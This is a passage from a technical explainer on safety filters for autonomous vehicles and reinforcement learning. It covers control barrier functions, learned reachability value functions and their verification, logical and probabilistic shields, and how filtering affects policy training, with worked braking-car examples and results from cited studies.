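The term αh can be replaced by any strictly increasing function α(h) that is zero when h is zero. Ames and colleagues prove that if a controller keeps a system inside a closed and bounded set, h satisfies the condition there for some choice of α, so in principle the general form rules out no such controller. They also show that a system that starts slightly outside the set will drift back to it if the condition holds there as well. The condition doesn't hold outside the set for the braking car, because returning would take more than full braking.

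On each cycle, the filter looks for the command u that

- minimises ‖u − u_task‖², as in a predictive safety filter, and
- satisfies dh/dt ≥ −αh.

In most models of vehicles, the command u enters the rate of change of the state linearly, so the condition is a linear inequality in u. A problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints is a *quadratic program*, and computers solve small ones quickly. Ames and colleagues cite related controllers that ran 200 to 1,000 times a second on a walking robot and on scale-model cars.

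Their own version combines safety with a performance goal. For cruise control, the goal is a set speed. The program can miss that speed, with a penalty, but it must always satisfy the barrier condition. The car therefore drives at its set speed on an open road and slows behind slower traffic without a separate rule for switching between the two.

### The running example

For the car, h = p − v²/12. The distance p shrinks at rate v, and the speed changes at rate u, the commanded acceleration. So

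dh/dt = −v − vu/6,

and the barrier condition becomes u ≤ 6αh/v − 6.

At 40 m and 20 m/s, h is 6.67 m. With α = 1 per second, the acceleration limit is 6 × 6.67/20 − 6 = −4 m/s². If the network commands acceleration, the closest permitted command is braking at 4.0 m/s².

| α (per second) | Limit on the command at 40 m | Where the filter starts to slow a car holding 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | brake at 5.0 m/s² or harder | 73.3 m |
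| 1 | brake at 4.0 m/s² or harder | 53.3 m |
| 3 | do not accelerate | 40.0 m |

Suppose the network keeps commanding acceleration and α is 1. The required braking rises from 4.0 m/s² to about 5.0 after one second and 5.5 after two, but never quite reaches 6. The car loses nearly all its speed in under four seconds, then creeps towards the obstacle ever more slowly without touching it. The command does not chatter, because a small change in the state changes it only slightly.

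Smoother braking has to start earlier. The switching filter lets the car hold 20 m/s until it is 34 m away, whereas the barrier filter with α = 1 starts to slow it almost 20 m before that. A larger α recovers some of that distance but makes the braking more abrupt. The value of α also has an upper limit, because the filter acts only once per cycle. If h falls at the maximum allowed rate, αh, for a whole cycle of length Δt, it drops by αhΔt, which must be less than h. Hsu and colleagues therefore require α to be below 1/Δt, which is 10 for a filter that runs ten times a second.

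### When the command does not affect the rate

If the car must stay at least 5 m from the obstacle, the function h = p − 5 correctly describes the states to avoid, but it fails as a barrier because its rate of change, −v, does not depend on the command. The condition becomes v ≤ α(p − 5), so in any given state either every command satisfies it or none does.

With α = 1 and the car holding 20 m/s, the filter passes every command, including full acceleration, until the car is 25 m from the obstacle. Any closer, no command satisfies the condition, and the car can no longer stop in time because it needs 33.3 m. The *relative degree* of h is the number of times one must differentiate it before the command appears. It is two here because acceleration changes speed directly and distance only through speed. Most limits on position have this problem.

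High-order barriers solve it by applying the barrier idea twice. Define a second function from the failed condition,

ψ = dh/dt + α₁h = −v + α₁(p − 5).

If ψ never becomes negative, then h meets its own barrier condition and stays positive. The command does appear in the rate of change of ψ, so the filter can enforce dψ/dt ≥ −α₂ψ, which works out as

u ≤ α₁α₂(p − 5) − (α₁ + α₂)v.

With both constants equal to 1, the car at 40 m and 20 m/s must brake at 5 m/s² or harder. If its brakes can always meet the formula's requirement, it never comes within 5 m of the obstacle. But the required braking rises to 7.7 m/s² after two-thirds of a second, and the brakes can deliver only 6 m/s². Ames and colleagues warn that their construction for higher relative degrees may also fail when commands have limits, and in 2016 they called the design of barriers for that case an open question. The function p −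 v²/12 avoids this problem because it includes the 6 m/s² limit.

### Why valid barriers are hard to find

For h to be a valid barrier, every state in the set must have at least one available command that satisfies the condition. The time-to-collision rule from the first section, written as h = p − 1.5v, fails this requirement. The command appears in its rate of change, but at 20 m/s and a distance of 30 m, on the edge of the set, the condition requires braking at 13.3 m/s², which is more than the vehicle can achieve. The quadratic program has no solution, so the filter has no approved command to send.

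The first cruise-control barrier of Ames and colleagues has the same form. It is the gap to the car ahead minus the distance travelled in 1.8 seconds, based on the rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h. The barrier was valid because they placed no limit on wheel force. In simulation, the car kept its distance but exceeded normal comfort limits on acceleration. They then worked out by hand what the car could do with limited braking and built new barriers from the result.

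They did the same for lane keeping. If a car drifts sideways at speed w and can accelerate sideways at up to a, it needs a distance of w²/(2a) to stop drifting. The barrier is the distance to the lane limit minus this stopping distance, as in the running example but for sideways motion.

These derivations work because the best manoeuvre is obvious. Nobody has such a formula for a car that can brake and swerve at once among other moving cars. Sum-of-squares programming can search for barriers automatically, but it generally requires both the model and the barrier to be polynomials. Hobbs and colleagues describe finding a large enough safe set as the key challenge of the approach. The reachability value function V is a valid barrier wherever it is smooth, so a designer who has V can get both the largest safe set and gentle intervention, but computing V again requires a grid.

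### Learned value functions

A neural network can store an approximate V without a grid. Some researchers train the network by sampling states and adjusting it to shrink the difference between the two sides of the recursion. Others use reinforcement learning, which needs only a simulator. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the network learns a score for each pair of state and command, with the distant future discounted. Training on the margin g works better than training only on whether the system crashed, because the network also learns from near misses.

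In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches. They train backwards from the end of the game in short stretches of time, freezing each stretch before starting on the one before it. The best move in a game of this kind is nearly always an extreme one, such as full braking or full steering lock, so to find the best command in a state they try the upper and lower limits of each control and keep whichever leads to the higher value. They also try both limits of the disturbance, but keep whichever leads to the lower value.

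They then measured how reliable the resulting networks were. In one test, a simulated quadrotor with 13 state variables had to fly through a gate under strict speed limits. They recorded the share of states that each network classified as safe and the share of starting states from which its policy avoided failure. They also looked for a part of the region classified as safe where sampling could certify, with near-certain confidence, that at most 1% of states led to failure.

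| Method | Rated safe | Policy succeeded | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier equation-based method | 2.1% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Earlier reinforcement learning method | 67.7% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Feng and colleagues | 3.7% | 4.8% | 3.7% |

The low success rates mostly reflect the task, because gravity pulls the system past a speed limit from most random starting states, whatever the controller does. In the middle row, the unverified network rated two-thirds of all states safe, but its own policy failed from every state the researchers tried. A filter built on this network would have approved commands leading to certain failure.

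The new method also scales well. In a second test, two cars had to pass each other on a road narrowed by a stranded vehicle. The policy succeeded in all but 286 of 100,000 runs from ordinary traffic positions, while the earlier methods succeeded in less than 4% of runs. In simulated racing, the network took an overhead image of more than 16,000 pixels as input and was used to filter a deliberately poor driving policy. There were no collisions in 50 trials of 40 seconds, at average speeds above 9 m/s. Without the filter, about half the trials ended in a collision.

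The filter was then tested on a small physical car, which drove ten laps of a new track at up to 1.5 m/s without a collision. Without the filter, the policy crashed three times on its first lap. These are good results for a method with no grid, but 50 clean trials are consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 6% per trial. The physical car also needed a motion-capture system in the room to track its position, because its own laser scanner was too slow.

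Tabbara (2025) points out in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* that the value a learned V predicts for a state may differ from the margin the learned fallback actually achieves from there. Tabbara corrects for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a model's past errors to set a margin for future ones. Suppose that V overstated the final distance by less than 1.5 m in 99% of test runs. A filter that switches to the fallback when the predicted distance falls to 1.5 m, instead of zero, then allows for nearly all such errors. The resulting guarantee is probabilistic and depends on the machine meeting states like those in the test runs.

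### Proving that a learned barrier is valid

Researchers also train networks to serve as barriers by penalising violations of the barrier condition at sampled states. A network that satisfies the condition at a million samples may still break it between them, and a single violation on the boundary can let the system leave the set. A proof therefore has to cover every state in the set, and it has to account for the network's slope as well as its output, because dh/dt depends on the slope.

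Engineers usually verify a learned barrier with an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. The solver searches for a state that violates the barrier condition, and if it proves that none exists, the barrier is valid. According to *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026), most verification methods for learned barriers rely on these solvers, which scale poorly to deep networks because their running time can grow exponentially.

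Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, replace the exact search with a cruder one. They cut the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and their equivalents in more. Over each piece, they enclose the network, its slope and the model of the machine between simple linear functions. Each piece then has one of three outcomes:

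- If even the pessimistic bounds satisfy the barrier condition, it holds everywhere in the piece.
- If even the optimistic bounds violate it, the barrier is invalid, and the piece supplies a counterexample.
- If the bounds are too loose to tell, the program splits the piece along its longest edge and tries again.

On one benchmark, this method verified a network in 1.7 seconds, while an SMT solver took more than ten minutes. It verified a larger network with 512 neurons in under two and a half minutes, and the solver timed out. On another problem, the method needed to split the state space into three million pieces and took about 36 minutes, even though the network had only two layers of 64 neurons. The method scales well to larger networks, but the number of pieces can grow as fast with the number of state variables as the number of cells in a grid does.

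A counterexample shows that the barrier has failed, so engineers add it to the training data, retrain the network and verify it again. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) applies this loop to a reachability network that scores pairs of state and command. Such a network can filter commands without a model of the machine, but it is harder to verify because the proof must cover all commands as well as all states.

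Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, argue that most of this work is unnecessary because a machine visits only a tiny part of its state space. They check the barrier while the machine is running, and only in the region it could reach in the next few seconds. A single path through a six-variable space needs about 100 grid points, compared with a trillion for the whole space. In practice the monitor must cover a region around the path, because the controller's future commands are not known in advance.

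The check also has to finish in time. If the monitor reads the state every ε seconds and the emergency action takes T seconds, each check must cover the next T + 2ε seconds and finish within ε seconds. The car in the running example needs 3.3 seconds to stop, and ε is 0.1 seconds, so its monitor would have 0.1 seconds to verify the barrier over everything the car could do in the next 3.5 seconds. Henzinger and colleagues tested their monitor on a simulated satellite rendezvous, where it detected violations with little extra computation.

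An offline proof shows before the first drive that the barrier has no gaps. A run-time check may find a gap while the car is moving, and the car then needs an emergency action that is safe without the barrier. Full braking is such an action if the warning comes while there is still room to stop.

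## Shields built from logical rules for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called the learner repeatedly observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. It adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to collect more reward over time. To learn which actions earn more reward, it has to try some whose results it can't predict. On a real vehicle, some of those trials would end in crashes. A designer can assign a large negative reward to a crash, but the learner receives it only after crashing, and one crash is rarely enough to change the policy.

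A shield is a filter that can prevent these crashes from the first trial on. It is built from a logical rule and a finite model of what can happen, rather than from equations of motion like the filters in the previous sections. Bloem and colleagues proposed the idea in 2015 for software systems in general, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted it to learners.

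### From a rule to a shield

The designer first writes the rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to the usual "and", "or" and "not". G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". The rule G(not crashed) describes a failure set like those in earlier sections, but the logic can also express rules about the order of events. One of the examples in the paper is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Its inlet valve must also keep each setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear. With one step per second, half of the valve rule is

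G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

If the valve is open at one step and closed at the next, it must stay closed for two more steps. Whether the valve may move depends on when it last moved, so no set of forbidden water levels can express this rule.

The method accepts only safety rules, whose violations always show up after a finite number of steps. For example, "the car never runs a red light" is a safety rule, but "the car eventually arrives" is not, because the car might still arrive however long it has been driving.

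Software translates the rule into an *automaton*, a machine with a finite number of states that reads events one step at a time and stores only what it needs to detect a violation. The valve's automaton has six states that record the current setting and how recently it changed, plus an error state. The designer also supplies an *abstraction*, a finite model that lists everything the environment might do after each action, without probabilities. The tank's abstraction has one state per litre of water. Pairing the six valve states with the 100 water levels gives 600 combinations, and two special states bring the total to 602.

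These states are the positions in a *safety game*, which resembles the reachability game in the previous section except that each outcome is either a win or a loss. One player picks the actions, and the other picks what the environment does from the possibilities in the abstraction. The *winning region* contains the states from which the first player can avoid an error forever, so it is the maximal safe set of the finite model. The shield allows an action only if every possible next state lies in the winning region. In the tank example, the shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, because the valve must then stay open for three seconds, during which six litres could flow in while nothing flows out.

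Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the learner never breaks the rule as long as the environment behaves as the abstraction allows. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, the learner could then break the rule whatever it did afterwards.

### A car on a row of cells

Suppose a car drives along a row of cells towards a stationary obstacle. Its speed is 0, 1 or 2 cells per step. At each step it changes speed by at most one and then moves at the new speed. The rule is that it never enters the obstacle's cell.

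The backward computation starts with every state that is not a crash. It deletes each state from which every action leads to a crash or to an already deleted state, and repeats this until nothing changes. The first pass deletes one state, speed 2 with no free cells ahead, because even braking moves the car one cell forward. The car can reach that state only when it has two free cells ahead, by accelerating from speed 1 or by staying at speed 2. In both cases it can brake instead, so the second pass deletes nothing and the computation ends. If the top speed were 3, the second pass would delete the state with two free cells at speed 3, because braking there leads to speed 2 with no free cells, which the first pass deleted.

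The shield is then a table of the actions that stay in the winning region.

| Free cells ahead | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | keep | brake | none, the car will crash |
| 1 | accelerate, keep | keep, brake | brake |
| 2 | accelerate, keep | keep, brake | brake |
| 3 or more | accelerate, keep | accelerate, keep, brake | keep, brake |

When the car is moving at speed 1 with two free cells ahead, the shield blocks "accelerate" and permits "keep" and "brake". Accelerating would take the car to the last free cell at speed 2, and it would crash one step later.

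The environment has no choices in this game because the obstacle never moves. If the obstacle were a slow car, the environment would choose whether it stayed put or moved one cell forward. Staying put is always worse for the car behind, so the table would be the same.

### Offering a list or correcting a choice

A designer can place the shield before or after the learner. A shield placed before the learner gives it a list of safe actions to choose from at every step, so the learner must be able to handle a changing list. A shield placed after the learner checks the chosen action and replaces it if unsafe. This placement also works with a finished policy that no longer learns, and the policy needs no information about the shield.

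A correcting shield that always substitutes the same action can change the learner's choice more than safety requires. In the example, it might replace "accelerate" with "brake" when "keep" would also have been safe. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the learner rank several actions, and the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. The designer must also decide whether a rejected action earns a penalty or the reward that its replacement earned. In both cases the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

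Some learning algorithms provably converge to the best policy when the environment is a Markov decision process with fixed probabilities. A shield preserves that guarantee if the shield and the environment together still form such a process, which imposes two conditions:

- The learner must observe the shield's state as well as the environment's.
- If every action in the learner's ranking is unsafe, the shield must draw the replacement from a probability distribution that does not change over time. The distribution may depend on the current state and the ranking.

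The first condition matters for the tank, where the permitted actions depend on how long ago the valve moved. It adds no requirement for the car, because the car's distance and speed already determine what the shield allows. The result only preserves a guarantee that the algorithm already had. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023), shields that reject actions have no convergence guarantee in deep reinforcement learning, where the policy is a large neural network.

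### How the first shields performed

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in several simulations. In a 9 × 9 grid with four bombs, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. The shield took 2 seconds to compute, and only the robots without it accumulated negative rewards. A second grid added a moving opponent, and its shield took 0.6 seconds to compute. In the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, but not too early without any divers on board. The shield prevented all violations of these rules and left the score unchanged. The version of the paper published in 2018 replaces Seaquest with a Pac-Man game with one ghost, in which the shielded player cleared the maze in every game, including the first.

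In the experiment closest to driving, a simulated car circled a block in a square 480 pixels wide. A neural network chose among eight headings, and the shield's input showed which sides had a wall less than 60 pixels away. The car never crashed with the shield, but without it was still crashing after about 150 training episodes.

These results confirm that the construction works when the abstraction is accurate, which was easy to achieve in these tests. The designers of the grid worlds had an exact model. The car moved 3 pixels per step and could turn 7.5 degrees, so its turning radius was about 23 pixels and a warning at 60 pixels left ample room. In Seaquest, the learner had only the screen image, but the shield read depth and oxygen directly from the simulator. A shield on a real car would have to get its inputs from sensors.

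Researchers have since widely studied and extended the theory, but *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that it still has few applications in reinforcement learning research. The paper offers software that connects shields to Gymnasium, a standard interface for training environments.

### Shields that accept some risk

The shields described so far block every action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. On a busy road, almost every action carries some risk, so such a shield may leave the car with nothing to do. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, use a model with probabilities instead. For each action a, their software computes risk(a), the lowest achievable probability of a violation after that action, assuming that the safest possible choices follow. The shield allows the action if

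δ × risk(a) ≤ the risk of the safest action,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it blocks nothing. At δ = 0.5 an action may be at most twice as risky as the safest one. The rule always leaves at least one action, even where every option is dangerous.

They tested the shield on Pac-Man, using a model of the ghosts' behavior learned by watching them in small mazes. They left out the dots that Pac-Man eats, which affect the score but not safety, and this shrank the model of a typical maze from 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². Even so, the shield looked only ten steps ahead, and the one for the largest maze took five and a half hours to compute. The table gives the share of games won over 300 training games.

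| Maze | Ghosts | Won without shield | Won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

With three or four ghosts, a ten-step horizon was too short to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded. The shield checks a fixed number of steps without requiring that the last state be safe, so, like a predictive filter with no terminal set, it can allow actions that lead to danger beyond the horizon.

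A second gap is in the rule itself, which compares risks at one step and doesn't limit their total. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a run of bad choices can make a violation likely. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example equivalent to three hazards in a row, each with a 10% chance of disaster. The agent can avoid the first two but not the third, so its risk is at least 10%. Facing either of the first two raises the risk from that point on to 19%, which is less than double, so a shield with δ = 0.5 allows it both times. An agent that faces all three has a 27.1% chance of disaster, even if the designer wanted at most 20%.

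Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can fully solve this problem. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent left or right, each side offers a safe action and a fatal one, and the designer accepts a 50% risk of a fatal outcome. A policy that takes the fatal action on only one side meets this limit, but a policy that takes it on both sides does not. When the agent is on the left and proposes the fatal action, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done on the right. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with the acceptable policy that is fatal only on the left. If it allows the action, it must block the fatal action on the right to keep the risk within the limit, and so it interferes with the acceptable policy that is fatal only on the right.

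They therefore build shields that keep the total risk below the limit and allow as many choices as they can within it. In one test, a simulated delivery drone had a 24% chance of crashing without a shield, and the limit was 20%. A variant of the relative rule, based on the difference in risk instead of the ratio, blocked nothing. A shield that blocks all avoidable risk brought the chance of crashing to zero but allowed only 21% of the drone's choices. The new shield, built up during flight, kept the chance at 16% and allowed 54% of choices.

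### When the state is uncertain

All of these shields need to know which state the vehicle is in. Suppose the car on the row of cells is at speed 1 and its sensor can't tell whether two or three cells are free. Accelerating is safe only if three are free, so the shield has to block it. Checking that each possible state has a safe action is not always enough, because the shield needs one action that is safe in all of them. If an obstacle in fog may be in the left lane or the right, the car could swerve safely if it knew which, but no single swerve is safe in both cases.

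*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) extends shields to problems where the system's state is only partly observable. It works with beliefs, which give the probability of each possible state based on everything observed so far. Even a model with a few states has infinitely many beliefs, because the probabilities can take any value. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* uses noisy sensor readings to adjust the policy towards safer actions instead of allowing or forbidding each action.

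### Cutting a continuous vehicle into cells

A real car has a continuous position and speed, so designers have to divide its states into cells before they can solve a finite game. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) describes a tool that does this with a rectangular grid. The tool first keeps the cells that lie entirely inside the permitted region, then repeatedly removes those from which no action is sure to lead to a remaining cell.

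The choice of grid can make the shield too restrictive to use. Suppose the car from the running example is checked every tenth of a second, and its states are divided into cells 5 m long and 2 m/s wide, with a separate cell for a speed of zero. Full braking reduces its speed by 0.6 m/s per cycle, so a car in the cell from 20 to 22 m/s may still be in that speed range one cycle later. The finite model records only the cell, so it has to allow for the car staying in that range forever. It also has to allow for the car moving one cell closer on every cycle, because a car at the near edge of its cell would do so. In the model, then, a car under full braking may never slow down, so the computation deletes every state in which the car is moving, and the resulting shield would never let a parked car start moving.

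Speed cells 0.6 m/s wide solve that problem, because each cycle of braking then lowers the car's speed by one cell. But the model must still allow a full 5 m distance cell for each of the 34 cycles the car needs to stop from 20 m/s, so the shield would require 170 m for a stop that takes 33.3 m. Distance cells 10 cm long cut this to about 38 m, but the grid then has 50 times as many cells.

*Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) attributes this kind of overcaution to grids that do not line up with the way the system moves, and notes that in extreme cases no grid works. It proposes changing coordinates before dividing the state space into cells. In the running example, a designer can replace the distance p with h = p − v²/12, which stays constant under full braking. A car braking fully then stays in the same h cell, so rounding errors do not build up. Even with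 the original coarse cells, the shield would start braking 38 m from the obstacle, compared with 34 m for the exact filter. However, the designer must already have a formula for the safe set, as with a hand-made barrier function.

For complicated machines, it is too hard even to work out which cells can follow which. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) instead simulate sample points from each cell and record where they end up. The model leaves out any move that no sample makes. They accept that hard guarantees are "out of reach" with this method and report statistical ones.

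### When the abstraction leaves something out

A shield's guarantee depends on its abstraction including everything the real environment can do. Suppose the obstacle in the row of cells is really a car that can roll backwards one cell per step, and the abstraction omits this move. At speed 1 with one free cell ahead, the shield permits "keep", which is provably safe in the abstraction. The controlled car moves into the last free cell just as the other car rolls into it, and they collide.

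If the abstraction includes the move but doesn't limit how far the other car can roll back, that car can eventually hit even a stationary car, so the winning region is empty and the shield has no safe action to choose. The designer therefore has to set a limit, and the guarantee holds only if the other car stays within it.

A shield built exactly as Alshiekh and colleagues describe stops blocking anything once the environment departs from the abstraction, even harmlessly. The shield only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction, so the construction counts any departure as a win for the learner, and every action after that also counts as winning. If the other car rolls back while it is still far away, for example, the learner could later accelerate into it without the shield intervening. A designer can avoid this by looking up the state afresh on every step, if distance and speed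 are enough to determine it, or by treating the departure as an alarm that triggers a fallback.

Engineers can estimate the environment's moves from data, as Jansen and colleagues did for the ghosts, instead of listing them by hand. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) found that shields that treat estimated probabilities as exact often missed their safety target with small and moderate amounts of data. Their shield puts an interval around each probability and plans for the worst values inside it. It met the target in all their tests, but they measured this on only 15 episodes per run, so their theorem is stronger evidence than the experiments. With too little data, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the target.

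Sampling can't show that an event never happens. The largest experiments used 20,000 samples for each action in each state, all from a simulator. An event that follows an action once in 20,000 times has a 37% chance of never appearing in that many samples. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues deal with this by assuming either that the designer knows which events are possible or that every possible event has at least some known minimum probability. Nobody can determine that minimum from road data, so someone has to choose it.

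## What happens when a policy is trained with a filter in place

A filter can prevent crashes starting with the first training trial, but the policy then learns only from experience with the filter active. A designer can also train the policy without the filter in a simulator, where crashes do no harm, and add the filter when the policy is deployed in a real vehicle. Either approach can leave the policy poorly suited to the conditions in which it operates.

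Suppose a network trained without a filter has learned to hold 20 m/s until it is 34 m from the obstacle and then brake fully. Engineers then add a filter designed for brakes that may deliver only 5 m/s², so it must take over at 40 m. The filter overrides the network on every approach, and the car chatters as in the earlier example with these brakes. Oh and colleagues cite several earlier studies that reported this kind of oscillation.

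Training a network behind the filter doesn't teach it to brake near obstacles. The filter brakes there whatever the network proposes, so a network that always commands full acceleration can earn as much reward as one that brakes by itself. A network trained this way would crash if someone switched the filter off.

### Masking, replacement and projection

How well a policy learns behind a filter depends partly on how the filter restricts its commands. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts 47 published works into three groups. To compare the groups, suppose the barrier filter has α = 1, the car is at 40 m and 20 m/s, and the network proposes accelerating at 1 m/s². The safe commands are braking at 4 to 6 m/s².

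- *Replacement* discards the proposal and substitutes a safe command that need not resemble it. This can be the fallback, here full braking, or a random draw from the safe range.
- *Projection* substitutes the safe command closest to the proposal, here braking at 4 m/s². Predictive safety filters and control barrier functions work this way.
- *Masking* restricts the policy before it chooses. If there are only a few possible actions, the mask sets the probability of each unsafe one to zero and scales up the rest. For continuous commands, Krasowski and colleagues squeeze the policy's whole range into the safe range. If the car can accelerate at up to 3 m/s², the range from −6 to +3 shrinks to −6 to −4, and the proposal of +1 becomes about −4.4. (They use this only where the two ranges have the same centre, but the arithmetic is the same.)

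Masking requires computing the whole set of safe commands on every cycle, which can take too long. Replacing an unsafe command with a fallback only requires checking the one command the policy proposed.

The filtering method also changes which actions the learner tries. Projection moves every unsafe proposal to the edge of the safe range, so the learner tries braking at exactly 4 m/s² far more often than at 5. Random replacement spreads the trials evenly over the safe range. Masking keeps the pattern of the policy's own exploration but compresses it into the safe range.

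### Which command earns the reward

After the filter has turned +1 into −4, the car moves and a reward arrives. The learning algorithm has to credit that reward to a command, and Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways of doing so:

- credit the proposal, +1;
- credit the proposal, but subtract a penalty because the filter had to intervene;
- credit the executed command, −4;
- store two records, one with the penalised proposal and one with the executed command.

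When the filter replaces the policy's command, the executed command produces the reward, so training can credit the reward to that command. This suits off-policy algorithms better, because they can learn from commands the current policy did not choose. On-policy algorithms assume that the current policy chose every command in their data, which is false whenever the filter steps in.

Krasowski and colleagues compared these options on two simulated balancing tasks, one with a pendulum and one with a quadrotor flying in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms with ten training runs each. No filtered policy ever broke the safety limits, while the unfiltered ones still broke them after training had converged.

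On the quadrotor, random replacement earned more reward on average than projection or masking, and it intervened less often. Penalising the proposal gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions under both replacement and projection, and beat the average unfiltered policy. Crediting the executed command helped projection but made replacement worse. In these tasks, the balance point is both the best place to be and a very safe one. A car in traffic often has to pass close to danger to make progress, so the ranking may not carry over to driving.

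### When many proposals become one command

Without a penalty, crediting the reward to the proposed action worked much worse under projection than under replacement. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) analyse a likely reason, which they call *action aliasing*, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. At 40 m and 20 m/s, the barrier filter turns every command from −4 to +3 into braking at 4 m/s², so proposals of −3 and +3 lead to the same next state and reward.

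A filter that replaces many commands with the same one is a problem for actor-critic algorithms, which train two networks. The critic estimates the future reward that follows a command, and the actor, which is the policy, shifts its commands toward those with higher estimates. If the filter turns every command from −4 to +3 m/s² into braking at 4 m/s², an accurate critic gives them all the same value, so the actor has no direction to move in. If the best command is braking at 5 m/s², an actor that outputs +1 may never reach it, and the car keeps braking at 4. With two controls, such as braking and steering, the actor loses the critic's guidance only in the direction at right angles to the edge of the safe set.

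A designer can treat the filter as part of the environment, as above, or build it into the policy as a final layer and train through it. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same either way. The final layer doesn't remove the aliasing. If the proposal moves from +1 to 0, the output stays at −4, so the gradient through the layer is zero. When the filter is part of the environment, the critic is never perfectly accurate, and its errors can leave some gradient for the actor to follow.

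One study compared two designs, one that treats the filter as part of the environment and one that builds it into the policy, on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task with obstacles and a building's energy system. It proves that the two designs give identical updates for one common type of algorithm, in which the policy is stochastic and the critic rates only states. With a deterministic policy, treating the filter as part of the environment often did better, and several runs with the built-in filter failed to converge.

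#### Penalties for triggering the filter

A penalty can restore the missing slope. The usual choice is

w ‖u − u_safe‖²,

where u is the proposal, u_safe is the command that the filter executes and w sets the strength. In the example, a proposal of +1 costs 25w and a proposal of −3 costs only w, so the actor now has a reason to move towards braking. If the designer subtracts the penalty from the reward, the critic also learns which commands lead to interventions later on. The policy can then learn to slow down before the filter would act at all.

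With deterministic policies, penalties improved the built-in filter on all four tasks. With penalties, it matched or beat the penalised version of the other design, but took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. Markgraf and colleagues also report that Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig confirmed on a physical quadrotor that penalties that grow with the size of the correction are beneficial.

The penalty can also make a policy perform worse because it changes what the policy optimises. On the pendulum, a large w made some policies considerably worse. On the navigation task, where the shortest route runs close to the obstacles, every kind of penalty slightly lowered the return of the random policies. Penalising each intervention creates an incentive to stay further from obstacles than safety requires.

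### Does a permissive filter cost performance?

Oh and colleagues set out to refute the common view that filtering during training limits how good a policy can become. They compare two problems. In one, a policy must earn as much as possible without ever entering the failure set. In the other, the policy can propose anything, but a perfect filter corrects each command before it reaches the environment. Their theorem has three parts:

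1. The system stays in the maximal safe set throughout training, whatever the learning algorithm proposes.
2. If the algorithm converges on ordinary problems with fixed probabilities and bounded rewards, it also converges on the filtered one.
3. If a policy comes within ε of the best possible return in the filtered problem, then the same policy, running behind the same filter, comes within ε of the best return that any safe policy could earn.

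The second part resembles the convergence result for shields in the previous section and has the same limits for large neural networks. The third part extends the separation result from the first section to policies that are only nearly optimal, which are what training produces.

The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists and stays the same over time, that every episode starts in the maximal safe set, and that the environment's rules do not change. A filter more cautious than the perfect one can still reduce performance, as the first section showed. The theorem also covers the end result of training but not how long training takes, so action aliasing can still slow learning.

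Oh and colleagues ran their experiments on the simulated robot car from the first section. In one task the car had to reach a goal between four pillars, and in the other it had to drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. They compared their two filters, one with a learned monitor and one that simulates the fallback, with two baselines. One baseline ended the episode at each violation, and the other, constrained policy optimisation, limits the expected number of violations.

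On the goal task, both filtered policies earned about as much as the first baseline. The second baseline earned much less in the same training time but eventually caught up. On the circle task, the policy behind the simulating filter learned faster and ended with a clearly higher return than the others. The fastest laps run close to the wall, and Oh and colleagues suggest the filter kept the learner from wasting trials on crashes. The results support the claim that a good filter need not hurt performance, although neither filter was provably perfect and neither task had other traffic.

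The theorem gives no guarantee for a policy that runs without its filter. For example, if the task were to get as close to the obstacle as possible in the shortest time, a network that always commanded full acceleration could be optimal behind a perfect filter.

### Switching the filter off

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Execution*, measured how well driving policies drive without the filter used in their training. Their policy learns first by imitating recorded driving, then by reinforcement learning. It chooses a target point up to 10 m ahead, a filter based on barrier functions corrects the target if necessary, and a conventional controller steers the car towards it. For the test, they turned off the filter's corrections but kept the conventional controller.

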